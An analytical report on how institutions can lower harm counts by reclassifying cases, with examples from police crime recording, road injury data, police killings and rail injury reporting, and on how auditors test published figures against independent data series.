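# Detecting reclassification in harm statistics by comparing them with independent data

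## What reclassification does to a harm count

Many institutions publish counts of harm in their areas of responsibility, such as police counts of crimes, public health agencies' counts of deaths, and AI developers' counts of crashes, incidents and failed safety tests. The public tends to judge each institution by one figure, such as the number of violent crimes. The category behind that figure is the *headline category*. Very often the institution itself decides which cases go into this category, so the figure can improve while the harm stays the same.

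*Reclassification* means recording a case in a different category from the one the rules require, either at first entry or by a later change. The term applies whether a clerk picks the wrong code by mistake or on orders. The less watched category that receives the case is the *destination category*.

### From event to published total

Police recording in England and Wales is easy to follow because written rules govern nearly every step. *Crime recording process*, a guide from the police inspectorate HMICFRS, gives the example of a person who has collapsed in the street. The event cannot enter any police figure until someone reports it, so the first decision belongs to a victim or witness. If a passer-by phones the police, the call taker opens an incident log and gives it an "opening code" for public safety and welfare. Officers then make enquiries and learn that someone assaulted the person.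 They decide whether to record a crime on the balance of probability, and the victim's belief that a crime took place is usually enough. Staff then close the incident log with a new code, for violent crime, and open a crime record.

Whoever records the crime must also choose its type from the information at hand, normally within 24 hours of the report. The Home Office's *Crime Recording Rules for Front line Officers and Staff* (2025) list assaults of differing severity. Grievous bodily harm with intent carries a maximum sentence of life, grievous bodily harm without that intent and actual bodily harm each carry a maximum of five years, and assault without injury carries a maximum of six months. The person recording the crime may not yet know how badly the attacker hurt the victim or what the attacker meant to do.

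For that reason the rules allow later changes. The force crime registrar, who oversees recording from outside the operational chain of command, and certain other authorised staff can change the type if new information arrives or the first choice was wrong. They must write down the justification. The Home Office calls any such change a re-classification. This report uses the term more narrowly, leaving out corrections that bring a record into line with the rules. The registrar also has the final say on whether the force records a crime or cancels the record, according to the glossary of HMIC's *Crime-recording* (2014), which the same inspectorate issued under its earlier name.

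The force then sends its records to the Home Office, which collates them with those of other forces, and the Office for National Statistics (ONS) publishes the totals. *What we found*, a review by the Office for Statistics Regulation, the UK's statistics regulator, describes monthly and quarterly checks for errors and inconsistencies during this process. It also found that the Home Office does not monitor how forces check their own data and only asks them to confirm that the data are accurate. An assault recorded at the wrong level of severity is still a well-formed record, so a consistency check will not normally detect the error. The national total therefore depends on a category that somebody in the force chose, often on the first day.

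### Four ways for the figure to move

Mother Jones' *Just Like in “The Wire,” Real FBI Crime Stats Are “Juked”* describes a beating in Milwaukee, Wisconsin, that put a two-year-old boy in intensive care for six days. The police department filed it as a "simple assault", a category for a slap or a shove, and did not report simple assaults to the FBI as violent crimes.

*Non-recording* means leaving a reported case out of the records or cancelling its record. HMIC's *Victims let down by poor crime-recording*, based on an examination of more than 8,000 reports of crime in England and Wales, found that police had failed to record 19% of reported crimes, or over 800,000 a year. Violent and sexual offences were among the most likely to go unrecorded. A report that nobody wrote down leaves no trace, but a cancelled record does, and the Home Office's *Police recorded crime* dataset covers records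 that forces later transferred or cancelled.

A *definitional change* is an open change in the rules for what a category contains. In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, Public Health England counted the death of anyone in England who had ever tested positive, whatever the cause and however long after the test. In August 2020 the four UK nations adopted a new headline measure, which included only deaths within 28 days of a first positive test. That cut the total by 5,377, according to UKHSA's *Behind the headlines* (2020), a post on the government's public health blog. Doctors had put COVID-19 on the death certificate in just over half of the cases that a 28-day limit excluded, so the new rule was not simply more accurate. But the agency announced the change and published its size, so any reader could add the removed deaths back to the total.

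Police definitions also change. The web page where the Home Office posts its recording rules (Home Office, 2013) lists dozens of updates, the latest from July 2026. Under a 2017 rule, forces had to record stalking or harassment in addition to the most serious crime in an incident. The Home Office reversed that rule in 2023. Forces and the inspectorate told the Office for Statistics Regulation that police then recorded fewer malicious-communications offences in connection with stalking and harassment.

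The remaining possibility is *real change*, meaning that more or fewer harmful events took place. Kelman and Friedman, in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, studied a target that no patient in an English hospital emergency department should wait more than four hours. Using data from all 155 hospital trusts, they found large reductions in waiting between 2003 and 2006. They also looked for ways hospitals might have met the target at patients' expense and found no evidence of any, so the best reading is that patients really did wait less.

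### A worked example

Suppose an agency records 2,000 serious and 8,000 minor cases in one year. The next year the same number of each occur, but staff file 200 of the serious cases as minor. The published count of serious cases falls 10% to 1,800, the count of minor cases rises 2.5% to 8,200, and the total stays at 10,000. The table compares this with the other ways the serious count could fall by 200.

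| What happened in year two | Serious (published) | Minor (published) | Total (published) | Serious events that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Staff filed 200 serious cases as minor | 1,800 | 8,200 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| A new rule made 200 serious cases minor | 1,800 | 8,200 | 10,000 | 2,000 under the old rule |
| Staff left 200 serious cases unrecorded | 1,800 | 8,000 | 9,800 | 2,000 |
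| 200 fewer serious events took place | 1,800 | 8,000 | 9,800 | 1,800 |

A case that changes category still counts toward the total, so readers can't identify reclassified cases from the total alone. The total can stay steady even when many cases have been reclassified.

The destination category is not much more help. If a share *f* of *S* serious cases moves into a category that already holds *M* cases, the serious count falls by *f*, but the destination count rises by only *f* × *S*/*M*, which shrinks as *M* grows. Here that is 10% × 2,000/8,000, or 2.5%. Chance variation can easily hide a rise that small. If events occur independently, the year-to-year change in a category that averages 8,000 cases has a standard deviation of about 126 (the square root of 8,000 + 8,000), so the minor category would rise or fall by 200 or more in roughly one year out of nine by chance alone. Crimes and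 accidents tend to cluster, which makes the ordinary variation wider still. In the serious category, a change of 200 is more than three standard deviations, so the public sees a striking improvement in serious cases and nothing unusual in minor ones.

The published figures also don't show what caused a change. Non-recording produces the same three numbers as a real fall, and reclassification produces the same three as a new rule. If 200 attackers had truly done less damage than the year before, the agency would again publish 1,800 and 8,200. Only the last column, which the agency does not publish, distinguishes a real improvement from the other causes.

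Misfiling creates a false fall in the headline count only in a year when it starts or grows. If staff misfile 200 of 2,000 cases every year, the agency publishes 1,800 each year, which is too low but shows no false improvement. Something close to this seems to have happened in Milwaukee. The *Milwaukee Journal Sentinel* identified more than 500 aggravated assaults that police had filed as lesser offences between 2009 and early 2012, and the department then audited its records back to 2006. It found that it had recorded 20% of aggravated assaults as offences that are not counted in the violent crime rate, according to *Milwaukee Police Department misreporting violent assaults*, a notice from Investigative Reporters and Editors. Despite this large undercount, the corrected figures put the fall in violent crime from 2010 to 2011 at 2.4% instead of 2.3%, as Murphy (2012) reported in *“Indignant”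 Police Chief Defends Department’s Integrity*.

On the available evidence, Milwaukee's police department tolerated a bad recording system for a long time, which is a different failing from deliberately falsifying the figures. Of the 34,000 reports in the audit, staff had recorded 5,307 as less serious than they were and 1,176 as more serious. Errors in both directions suggest carelessness, though the split was uneven, at more than four to one. IRE also notes the newspaper's findings that clerks routinely replaced codes for dangerous weapons with generic ones, and that senior officials had raised the problem internally for years. An outside auditor who reported to the city's Fire and Police Commission in January 2013 nonetheless found no intentional alteration, and no pattern by district, officer or supervisor. The auditor blamed poor training and an obsolete records system, according to FOX6's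 *Milwaukee Fire & Police Commission publishes crime statistics audit*.

### The incentive, and Campbell's law

Recording 200 serious assaults as minor lowers the headline count by the same 10% as preventing them, and is much easier, since prevention takes officers, money and some luck. The temptation to reclassify arises wherever the people who classify cases, or their managers, are also held responsible for the count. It is strongest where the category depends on judgement, as it does with the severity of an injury, because a lenient classification is hard to distinguish from a dishonest one.

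Reclassification doesn't require an explicit order. John Eterno, a criminologist and retired New York police captain, and his colleague Eli Silverman surveyed 400 retired commanders who had served under CompStat, a system in which senior officers question precinct commanders about their crime numbers. Mother Jones reported that most of them described enormous pressure to under-report or misclassify serious crimes. Eterno said that after one meeting of shouting about the numbers, "you get the hint". Retired officers may hold grudges, so the survey is better evidence that the pressure existed than of how many cases were misclassified or left unreported because of it. Audits can estimate the number of cases. One in Los Angeles estimated that the city had 23% more aggravated assaults in 2014 than police had reported, according to POLICE Magazine's *Audit Finds LAPD Under Reported 2014 Aggravated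 Assaults by More Than 20%* (2015).

The direction of the error depends on what the overseers penalise. British police forces used to link crime recording to performance targets, which gave officers a reason to record fewer crimes. After 2014 the inspectorate began to grade forces on how many reported crimes they recorded, and to penalise only under-recording. Some forces then began to over-record. One told the Office for Statistics Regulation that after a poor grade it had started "recording everything", including crimes that it later had to cancel.

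In the 1970s the American psychologist Donald Campbell stated what is now called Campbell's law. The more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the social processes it is meant to monitor. His example of police clearance rates, the share of crimes that police solve, shows both effects. Officers can raise the rate by not recording a complaint until they have solved it. They can also reward a burglar with a lighter sentence for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which the burglar may not have committed.

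Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, and Kelman and Friedman's study gives a reason not to treat his principle as a strict law. The four-hour target put heavy pressure on hospitals, and some managers lost their jobs over waiting times, yet the study found no evidence in 155 trusts of the distortions that critics had predicted. It tested only for those distortions, so it could have missed others. Still, this one well-studied case is enough to show that pressure on a number does not by itself establish that anyone distorted it. Auditors can use high stakes to decide which numbers to check, but they need data to conclude that a number was distorted.

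### Why internal checks are not enough

Institutions do guard against the temptation. Some British forces now keep the staff who record crimes apart from the staff who monitor performance, a separation that one force called a "sterile corridor". Registrars audit samples of records, and the inspectorate audits the forces. These checks work: the inspectorate's estimate of the share of reported crimes that police recorded rose from 80.5% in 2014 to 92.4% in its 2021 to 2022 programme. (That improvement alone would raise the number of recorded crimes by about 15%, with no change in what the public reported.)

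But such checks rely on the institution's own records. An inspector who samples incident logs can find crimes that officers logged but never recorded as crimes, but not calls that nobody logged. Campbell described the same problem with clearance rates, where evasion was hard to detect because there was "no independent record of the complaints". Audits can also be small and infrequent. According to Mother Jones, the FBI reviewed six to nine police departments per state every three years, sampling 300 incidents from each, and otherwise relied on the agencies' integrity.

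An *independent series* is a count of the same or closely related events by someone who neither answers to the publisher nor gains from its headline figure. The Crime Survey for England and Wales is one example. Its interviewers ask households about their experience of crime, so a police officer's choice of category has no effect on the answers. The Office for Statistics Regulation considers it a better guide to long-term trends than police records, partly because changes in recording practice do not affect it. A series like this estimates the missing last column in the worked example.

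A comparison with independent data cannot explain a gap on its own. Over the pandemic as a whole, Public Health England reported fewer COVID-19 deaths than the ONS compiled from death certificates. In the weeks before August 2020, however, its counts were well above the ONS figures, and UKHSA gives that as the reason for the new measure. The counts were higher because Public Health England's definition included people who had died of other causes long after a positive test, not because any deaths had been reclassified.

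An auditor therefore first lists the categories a case could move into, then chooses an independent series, measures whether the published count diverges from it, and looks for the missing cases elsewhere in the publisher's figures. It is worth re-reading individual records only after these steps, to judge whether manipulation, error or real change explains the gap. The same steps apply, with some adjustment, to the crash counts, incident reports and safety-test results that AI developers publish about themselves.

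## Mapping the categories a case can be moved into

An auditor has to list the ways a case could leave the headline category before looking at trends, because a large agency has dozens of categories, and some will rise in any year by chance. If each of 20 categories has a 5% chance of an unusually large rise, at least one will show such a rise in about 64% of years. An auditor who starts from the figures will therefore often find a category where missing cases might have gone, even if none are missing. Making the list first limits the search to moves that the counting rules and the record system allow.

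The New York Police Department is a good main example because retired officers, police unions and outside reviewers have described how cases move through its records. The headline figure at its CompStat meetings covers seven major felonies: murder, rape, robbery, felony assault, burglary, grand larceny and car theft.

### Five routes

The most direct way to reclassify a case is to move it to a lesser category. Smith and Purtell (2006), in *Managing Crime Counts*, explain that the department treats an assault as a felony if it causes injury and involves a weapon or an object, even if the object is a telephone and the injury is a scratch. Some officers and prosecutors think this is too strict, so an officer may record a misdemeanour in good faith. A retired officer quoted in *Ex-Officer Study Reveals Rampant NYPD Stat Manipulation* listed other downgrades, including burglary to criminal trespass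 and robbery to grand larceny. Grand larceny is itself one of the seven felonies, so moving a robbery there lowers the count of violent crime but not the seven-felony total, and the auditor has to decide which of these figures the map is for.

The narrative in the case file often reveals this kind of move, because it describes force, a weapon or a break-in that the crime code leaves out. If the officer left those details out of the narrative too, the auditor needs a document that someone else wrote, such as a hospital record or a prosecutor's charge. Rayman (2012), in *New Evidence Emerges About Police Downgrading of Crimes*, reported that New York prosecutors upgraded 102 cases from misdemeanours to felonies in 2011. But charges exist only where police have a suspect, and prosecutors may know things the first officer did not.

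Staff can also reclassify a case by changing its recorded value or severity so that it crosses a threshold. In New York, a theft of more than $1,000 is grand larceny, and a smaller one is petit larceny, a misdemeanour outside the seven felonies. The value of used goods, such as a suitcase of two-year-old suits, is a matter of opinion. Retired officers told researchers that some commanders looked up stolen items on eBay to find a price lower than the victim's, according to The New York Times' *Retired Officers Raise Questions on Crime Data*. In a single file, the evidence would be a final value that differs from the first handwritten report or the victim's receipts. Across many files, it would be an unusually high number of thefts valued just under $1,000.

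The dollar threshold for grand larceny can determine how a great many thefts are classified. According to Smith and Purtell, grand larceny fell from 60% of all larcenies in 1986 to 37% in 1987, after the threshold rose from $250 to $1,000 in November 1986. They also describe how the FBI removed a similar opportunity to downgrade thefts. Its national crime index once counted only thefts above $50, and in the 1970s investigators found that police in Washington, D.C., were undervaluing stolen property to stay below that threshold. The FBI then began to count all larcenies, but CompStat still separates them by value.

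The third route uses an exclusion rule, which removes a case from the count altogether. Some hospital death measures, for example, exclude patients coded as receiving palliative care. In New York, a theft drops out of the count if it is recorded as "lost property", which is not a crime. According to CAP4Kids' *New York City*, the department's definition covers property that its owner cannot locate but not property that the owner thinks someone took. A lost-property report is therefore suspect if its narrative mentions a stranger, a broken lock or a bag that vanished while its owner looked away. If the narrative is too short to tell, an auditor can phone the owner.

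A case can also be left out of the headline figure while it is labelled "pending" or "undetermined". In New York, a complaint gets its number only when staff finalise the report, which can take about 24 hours, according to police testimony in citymeetings.nyc's *NYPD's process for tracking and ensuring timely processing of submitted reports* (2024). A one-day delay matters little, but longer delays can distort comparisons between years. White Collar Fraud's blog post *Is NYC's Reported Crime Reduction Real* (2026) cites the department's own researchers as finding that every initial crime figure from the past eight years later rose, recently by nearly 5%. Victims who come forward late may explain much of that. Still, if crime had not changed, comparing this year's first figures with last year's revised ones would show a fall of almost 5%. To find cases stuck at this stage, an auditor compares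 the date police received each report with the date they finalised it, and looks for calls that never led to a numbered complaint.

The last route is to merge several events into one. *Schoolcraft v. The City Of New York et al* (Silverman and Eterno, 2015), an expert report for a police whistleblower's lawsuit, quotes an article in which an official of New York's main police union listed this among the ways to fake a fall in crime. Some merging is legitimate, because under FBI rules police count only the most serious offence in an incident. A robbery in which the robber also punches the victim therefore counts as one crime, but three burglaries on one street are three crimes. Several dates, addresses or unrelated victims in one narrative would reveal an improper merger.

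Recording one event as several lesser offences can also lower the headline figure. Rayman describes a theft of an iPhone and an iPad in Manhattan that police recorded as two petit larcenies but prosecutors treated as a burglary. In another case, a man threatened shop staff with a razor, and police recorded menacing, weapons possession and shoplifting instead of robbery. Splitting adds to the total number of recorded offences but removes a felony, so an auditor should look for neighbouring complaints with the same place, time and victim.

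### What retired commanders reported

Written rules show which moves are possible, but an auditor has to ask staff which ones they actually use. The best-known attempt is Eterno and Silverman's survey of retired New York commanders. In September 2008 they mailed anonymous questionnaires to 1,200 retired officers ranked captain or above, and 491 replied. Of these, 323 had retired after 1995, the first full year of CompStat.

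About half of the questionnaire's respondents (157 of 309) said they knew of changes to crime reports, according to the Manhattan Institute's *Compstat and Its Enemies*. Of the 160 who answered a follow-up question on whether the changes were ethical, 53.8% called them highly unethical, 23.8% moderately unethical and 22.5% ethical. Respondents also rated the pressure to keep crime statistics honest on a ten-point scale, with an average of 6.52 among those who retired after 1995 and 7.18 among earlier retirees.

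The police department's spokesman objected that a hundred respondents might be remembering the same notorious incident, and that only 37 of the 323 had commanded a precinct. Eterno called the first suggestion "ludicrous", and the researchers answered the second by noting that commanders' aides and superiors had also replied. The Manhattan Institute article made the better criticism that the researchers had not asked respondents whether they had witnessed a change or merely heard of one, or whether auditors had caught it. The published summary also left out how many of the pre-CompStat retirees knew of changes, so readers had nothing to compare the later figure with.

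*Police Manipulations of Crime Reporting* (Eterno, Verma and Silverman, 2014) reports a second survey, from 2012, that supplied that comparison. The researchers emailed 4,069 retired officers of all ranks, received 1,962 replies and analysed 1,770. They asked whether officers had "personal knowledge" of anyone changing a crime report to make the numbers look better. Of those who retired between 1981 and 1993, 30.3% said yes, compared with 34.5% for 1994 to 2001 and 55.5% for 2002 to 2012. The small difference between the first two groups suggests that CompStat did not create the practice, though the practice may have become more common later. The researchers concede that officers could still have heard about a change from someone else, and that they may misdate what they remember.

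Both surveys are more useful for identifying the categories cases are moved into than for counting the cases. In the second survey's open comments, two officers described reclassifications that an auditor could test for. One described a robbery recorded as a misdemeanour larceny and a misdemeanour assault, and the other described larcenies recorded as lost property.

### What the internal audits could not see

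In January 2011 the police commissioner, Raymond Kelly, appointed three former federal prosecutors as the Crime Reporting Review Committee. They examined the department's audits from 2009 to 2011 but did not independently re-read the city's crime complaints. Their report came out in July 2013.

The most common downgrades involved stolen property, according to *Here's Why the NYPD Changes Your Stolen Property to Lost Property*. Larcenies became lost property, and robberies became larcenies because the report left out that the robber used force or that there were several attackers. In one case, a desk officer scratched out the values of stolen items to bring the total below $1,000.

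The committee also found that the department's annual totals did not account for the errors its audits found in the lesser categories, where downgraded felonies would be. Using the error rates in those categories, the committee estimated that 2009 should have had over 2,000 more grand larcenies (Morganteen, 2013). It also estimated that 619 felony assaults were missing that year, a little under 4% of the published count, and 782 in 2010.

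These corrections had a smaller effect on the trend. DNAinfo's *NYPD Audit Finds Thousands of Crimes Were Downgraded* (2013) gives both versions of the change from 2009 to 2010:

| Category | Published change | Change with the committee's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | +4.8% | +5.4% |
| Felony assault | +1.1% | +2.0% |
| Burglary | −4.3% | −4.0% |
| Grand larceny | −3.6% | −2.9% |

Every correction makes the department's results for the year look worse, but none changes a reported decrease into an increase. On these figures, the errors that auditors could see were too small to account for New York's long decline in crime.

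The auditors could not catch other errors. Reports went through relatively few controls before entering the computer system, and the committee did not directly address how often manipulation occurred, according to Perdido 03's *Report Finds NYPD Crime Statistics Are Easily Manipulated* (2013), a blog post that reproduces a New York Times article. The audits mainly caught honest mistakes. The committee found "few other procedures in place" to guard against an officer who wanted to cheat, as quoted in Narmer's Place's *NYPD Downgrades Crimes Despite Its Best Efforts, Report Finds* (2013). A precinct with many errors in its larceny reports did not get closer checks on larceny at the next audit.

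The committee had no subpoena power. The officers it interviewed said they felt no pressure to manipulate reports, but Eterno told Morganteen that all the officers came from four precincts the department had chosen.

### The case for the department's controls

Smith and Purtell reached a much more favourable conclusion in 2006. They compared New York's controls with those of eight other large police departments and judged them the most thorough by far. New York's department audited every precinct twice a year. Its auditors traced a sample of radio calls to see whether a crime report followed, compared first drafts with final reports, and phoned every fifth complainant in the sample. They also checked an unusually large share of the forms used to change a crime's category after it was entered. These checks cover most of the five routes. The share of misclassified reports fell from 4.4% in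 2000 to 1.8% in 2004.

But the two scholars relied on written procedures and conversations with senior commanders, and acknowledged that they had neither watched an audit nor tested the sampling. Their study is good evidence that the department designed a strong system, but weaker evidence that the system worked as designed. The 2013 committee also called the audit programme "robust", so the two reviews disagree less than their main findings suggest.

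A low error rate in the destination category can also mean a larger percentage undercount in the headline category when the destination category is the larger of the two. New York recorded 85,369 petit larcenies and 48,763 grand larcenies in 2004. If 1.8% of the petit larcenies had really been grand larcenies, about 1,540 felonies would have been missing, or 3.2% of the published grand larceny count.

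The direction of the errors also matters. Auditors had reviewed 233,537 reports since 1999, moving 4,608 up to a more serious category and 972 down. Precincts had therefore understated crimes nearly five times as often as they had overstated them, an imbalance similar to Milwaukee's. Smith and Purtell took the ratio as a sign that the department leaned towards recording more serious crime, which is a fair description of the auditors. The auditors' strict reading of the law may explain part of the imbalance, since an officer who thinks a scratch is not a felony will tend to err downwards. An auditor should therefore ask for separate counts of the two kinds of error, by category and precinct.

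### Questions about the record system

The map also needs to show who can change a case's category, at what stage, and what trace the change leaves. In New York, supervisors review a complaint before it is final, and a follow-up form can change its category later. An audit that samples only the follow-up forms will miss changes that supervisors made before the complaint was final.

The next question is whether the system logs edits. A useful log keeps the old and new values, the time, the user and the reason, and it covers the narrative and property value as well as the crime code. Without a log, someone can overwrite a number in a database and leave no trace, unlike the desk officer who scratched out the values on paper. New York's policy is to keep the officer's first handwritten report, which auditors can compare with later versions. It also matters who has access. Washington's police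 agreed in July 2026 to audit and restrict access to their records system, according to D.C. Office of the Inspector General's *The Metropolitan Police Department's Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (2026).

The auditor should then ask whether anyone outside the chain of command learns of a change. The reporting officer knows what the victim described, so an automatic notice would let that officer compare the new classification with the victim's account. One retired New York officer told Eterno and colleagues that detectives noticed reclassified crimes because their squad received copies of the original complaints. Victims can also notice a change, but they rarely see how police classified their case. Some found out when they requested a copy of their complaint, and the 2013 committee recommended that precincts keep records of such requests.

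None of this helps when an officer never writes a report. To catch such cases, Eterno suggested to Mother Jones that internal affairs officers pose as victims and check whether colleagues record the complaints correctly.

### A map for theft

The table applies these steps to theft in New York. Splitting has its own row because it leaves different evidence from merging.

| Route | Rule that permits it | Field that changes | Data that would show it |
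|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery to larceny | Robbery requires force or a threat of force | Crime code, and often the narrative | Emergency-call recordings, calls to victims, prosecutors' charges |
| Grand to petit larceny | Theft is a felony above $1,000 | Property value | First handwritten report, receipts, a cluster of values just under $1,000 |
| Larceny to lost property | Lost property is not a crime | Report type | Narratives that describe a taking, calls to owners, the number of lost-property reports |
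| Theft left pending | A complaint gets its number when staff finalise it | Status and date finalised | Calls with no numbered complaint, age of open reports, later revisions to totals |
| Several thefts merged into one | Police count one incident once, under its most serious offence | Number of complaints | Several dates, addresses or unrelated victims in one narrative |
| One grand larceny split into petit larcenies | Separate incidents get separate complaints | Number of complaints, and the value on each | Complaints that share a victim, place and time |

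Smith and Purtell tested only the second row. They found that grand larcenies averaged 34.7% of all larcenies over eight years, with no trend, and concluded that the data were inconsistent with downgrading. But if police had filed thefts of every size as lost property, both kinds of larceny would have fallen together and grand larceny's share would have stayed the same. Between 1997 and 2004, grand larceny fell 15% and petit larceny fell 16%. Lost-property reports rose 44% over the same years, according to *Something's Missing* in the Village Voice, which obtained the figure through a freedom-of-information request. Police may have been relabelling thefts, or New Yorkers may have been losing more mobile phones. An auditor with this map would have known to check by calling the owners in a sample of the lost-property reports.

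## Choosing a series the publisher does not control

Phoning people whose property was recorded as lost, to ask whether it was stolen, would test one way that incidents could be moved out of the headline category. An auditor needs an independent series to learn whether the whole headline count is too low or is falling faster than the harm itself. Nearly every such series has gaps of its own, so the auditor has to judge each candidate before comparing it with the headline count.

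### What makes a series independent

The people who record the second series should not work for the publisher, because then one decision can determine both numbers. They should also gain nothing from a low figure. A contractor that reports injuries to a railway company is a separate organisation, but it may lose work if it reports many. Other incentives do no harm in themselves. For example, English hospitals record admissions partly to be paid by the health service, which gives them no reason to care how many road casualties the government publishes.

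The second recorder should apply its own category rules too. Hospital coders use an international list of diagnoses and causes of injury, so a police officer's idea of a "serious" injury does not affect which code they choose. The auditor also has to know who is missing from the series. English admissions data cover everyone who occupies a hospital bed, even for a few hours, but not people who are treated in an emergency department and sent home.

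Both series have to use the same methods over time. After 2015, British police changed how they record the severity of road injuries, but a few forces switched early. *Pedestrian injuries in collisions with pedal cycles*, a study of English collisions from 2005 to 2015, therefore includes a second analysis that excludes those forces.

Finally, the errors in the two series should be unrelated. Suppose the number of assaults stays the same, but police record 80 of every 100 one year and 60 the next, while hospitals record 70 in both years. The police count falls by a quarter while the hospital count stays flat, so the auditor can see that something is wrong. But if whatever kept victims away from the police also kept them away from hospital, both counts might fall by a quarter, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

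No type of series meets all these requirements for every kind of harm. The table lists the usual candidates.

| Series | Who records it | What it misses | How it can depend on the publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim surveys | Interviewers | Murders, people outside ordinary households, victims who refuse or forget; too few cases for rare crimes or small areas | The government may pay for the survey |
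| Hospital records | Clinical staff and coders | People who never reach a hospital ward; injuries with no recorded cause | Police may bring in the patient and describe the event |
| Death registration | Doctors, medical examiners, coroners | All non-fatal harm; causes the certifier leaves out | The certifier may work with the police |
| Insurance claims | Insurers | Uninsured people, small losses, claims nobody makes | Insurers may require a police report |
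| Emergency calls | Call takers | Events nobody phoned in; facts that came out after the call | Police may run the dispatch system |
| Court records | Court clerks | Unsolved crimes and cases that prosecutors drop | Police decide which cases to pass on |
| Press-based lists | Journalists and researchers | Events that no news outlet covered | Reporters may learn of events from police statements |

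Some of these gaps are large. French hospitals, for example, are supposed to record the cause of every injury but often don't. *Estimated number of seriously injured road users admitted to hospital in France* (Zullo, Large and colleagues, 2021) corrects for the missing causes by modelling which kinds of record lack one and giving more weight to similar records that have one.

### Road injuries in England

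British police fill in a form called STATS19 for each road accident they learn of in which someone is hurt. An officer classifies each casualty as slight, serious or fatal, usually soon after the accident. Gill, Goldacre and Yeates (2006), in *Changes in safety on England's roads*, compared these records with hospital admissions. In the police records, the rate of people killed or seriously injured fell 31%, from 85.9 per 100,000 in 1996 to 59.4 in 2004, but hospital admissions for traffic injuries showed no similar fall.

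The police definition of a serious injury includes every hospital admission, so the police count should have been at least as high as the number of admissions, but admissions were higher every year. The researchers also checked whether repeat admissions had hidden a real fall, but found no appreciable change in readmission rates. They concluded that the fall in non-fatal injuries probably came from less complete police data.

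This conclusion depends on hospitals admitting the same kinds of patients throughout. If they had started admitting people with milder injuries, perhaps for observation, admissions could have held steady while serious injuries fell. The Department for Transport examined this possibility in *Linking Police and Hospital data on Road Accidents in England* (2012), which matched individual casualties in police and hospital records for 1999 to 2009. The department used the overlap to estimate the total number of serious casualties, including those in neither set of records (a method called capture–recapture). The trend in this total looked more like the police trend than the hospital one. The share of casualties whom hospitals admitted seemed to have risen steadily, and there was no strong evidence that the share known to police had changed.

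The reply is plausible but not decisive. The department publishes the police-based figures, so it had some interest in the answer, and it called its own estimates illustrative. It may also have missed up to 20% of the true matches. Missed matches make the estimated total too high, and matching improved over the period, so if the correction for missed matches was imperfect, part of the estimated fall would be due to better matching.

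The matched records show misclassification more clearly. Every casualty who appeared in both sets had been in hospital, so police should have marked them all as serious. They marked only 58% as serious and the rest as slight. The error was most common for superficial injuries, but police also marked about a quarter of fractures and internal injuries as slight. The department found no clear sign that the error got worse over the decade. As in Milwaukee, a large and fairly steady error made the recorded level too low without creating much of a false trend.

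### Deaths caused by US police

Death registration is normally one of the better independent series, since the doctors who certify deaths have little stake in crime figures. It is much weaker for people killed by the police. Medical examiners and coroners certify these deaths, and many of them work for or within police departments. In some small rural counties, the coroner is also the sheriff. The death certificate has a box for how the injury occurred, but it doesn't instruct the certifier to mention police involvement. If the certifier doesn't mention it, coders will not assign the death to "legal intervention", the category for killings by police, and may classify it as an ordinary homicide.

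*Fatal police violence by race and state in the USA, 1980–2019* (2021), a study in *The Lancet*, compared death-certificate data with three lists that researchers and journalists had built from news reports and public records requests. Fatal Encounters includes every death during an encounter with police, whoever was responsible, while Mapping Police Violence and *The Guardian*'s The Counted include only people killed by police. The study used The Counted as the standard and adjusted the other two lists to match it.

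"Fatal police violence by race and state in the USA, 1980–2019" estimates that police violence killed 30,800 people between 1980 and 2018, and that the official data missed 17,100 of them, or 55.5%. The share missing ranged from 16.4% in Maryland to 83.7% in Oklahoma. Broad definitions in the press-based lists it compared with the official data could hardly produce such a range, so local differences in how officials certify deaths probably account for much of it.

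The estimate for recent years is much more reliable than the one for the whole period. The lists the study used begin in 2005, and The Counted covers only 2015 and 2016. The researchers had to assume that under-reporting before 2005 followed the patterns they measured later, adjusted for the share of recorded deaths that involved firearms.

For 2015, Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues (2017) made a more direct check in *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics* by matching deaths in The Counted to individual death records. According to the *Lancet* study, they estimated 1,166 deaths that year, of which the official data captured 524 and the newspaper's list 1,086. The list was therefore also incomplete, missing about 7% of deaths. The *Lancet* study assumed the list was complete, so its own estimate for 2015 was slightly lower, at 1,110.

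### Anchor series

When no outsider has counted the cases in question, an auditor can compare the categories that are easier to manipulate with an *anchor series*, a count of events that are hard to hide or relabel. The anchor series can even come from the publisher's own figures.

In April 2010, Britain's rail regulator used Network Rail's count of major workplace injuries to check its count of lesser ones. Network Rail, which runs most of the country's track, had to report two main kinds of workplace injury. "Major" injuries include most broken bones and amputations. "Lost time" injuries are lesser ones that keep someone from their full normal duties for more than three days. A manager can easily argue that a sore back falls short of that limit, but an amputation is harder to dispute. The regulator noticed that Network Rail was reporting about one lost-time injury for every major one, when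 lesser injuries should be considerably more common.

The company's chairman and the Unite union then agreed to an outside review by the Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB). RSSB's *Independent review of RIDDOR reporting by Network Rail and its contractors* (2011) found that the ratio had been about three to one in 2005. Lost-time injuries had fallen much faster than both major injuries and minor, non-reportable ones. Safer working could explain a fall in all three, but it is hard to see why it would mostly prevent those of middle severity.

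To estimate how many were missing, RSSB needed to know what the ratio should have been. Other industries gave a wide range of answers:

| Workforce | Lost-time injuries per major injury, 2008/09 |
|---|---|
| Network Rail maintenance and infrastructure projects | 1.4 |
| Construction employees | 2.1 |
| Extraction and utilities | 3.4 |
| London Underground track and signalling | 5.0 |

RSSB chose 2.7 to 3, which implied that 500 to 600 lost-time injuries had gone unreported over five years, or 37% to 42% of the total. With a ratio of two, close to the one for construction, the same arithmetic gives roughly half as many. (Britain's Health and Safety Executive thought that most industries under-reported lesser injuries, so the construction figure is probably too low.)

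The best support for RSSB's choice came after Network Rail briefed its staff and contractors again on the rules in 2010. The ratio rose to 2.7 within months. From a period in 2009 to the same period in 2010, the number of minor injuries recorded in the rail industry's national safety database barely changed, from 835 to 801, but the number classed as reportable rose from 32 to 82. Network Rail searched its old files and found only 76 more lost-time injuries, partly because the records held too little information. RSSB concluded that most of the under-reporting was deliberate, but found no evidence that directors tried to manipulate the figures.

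### New York's defence

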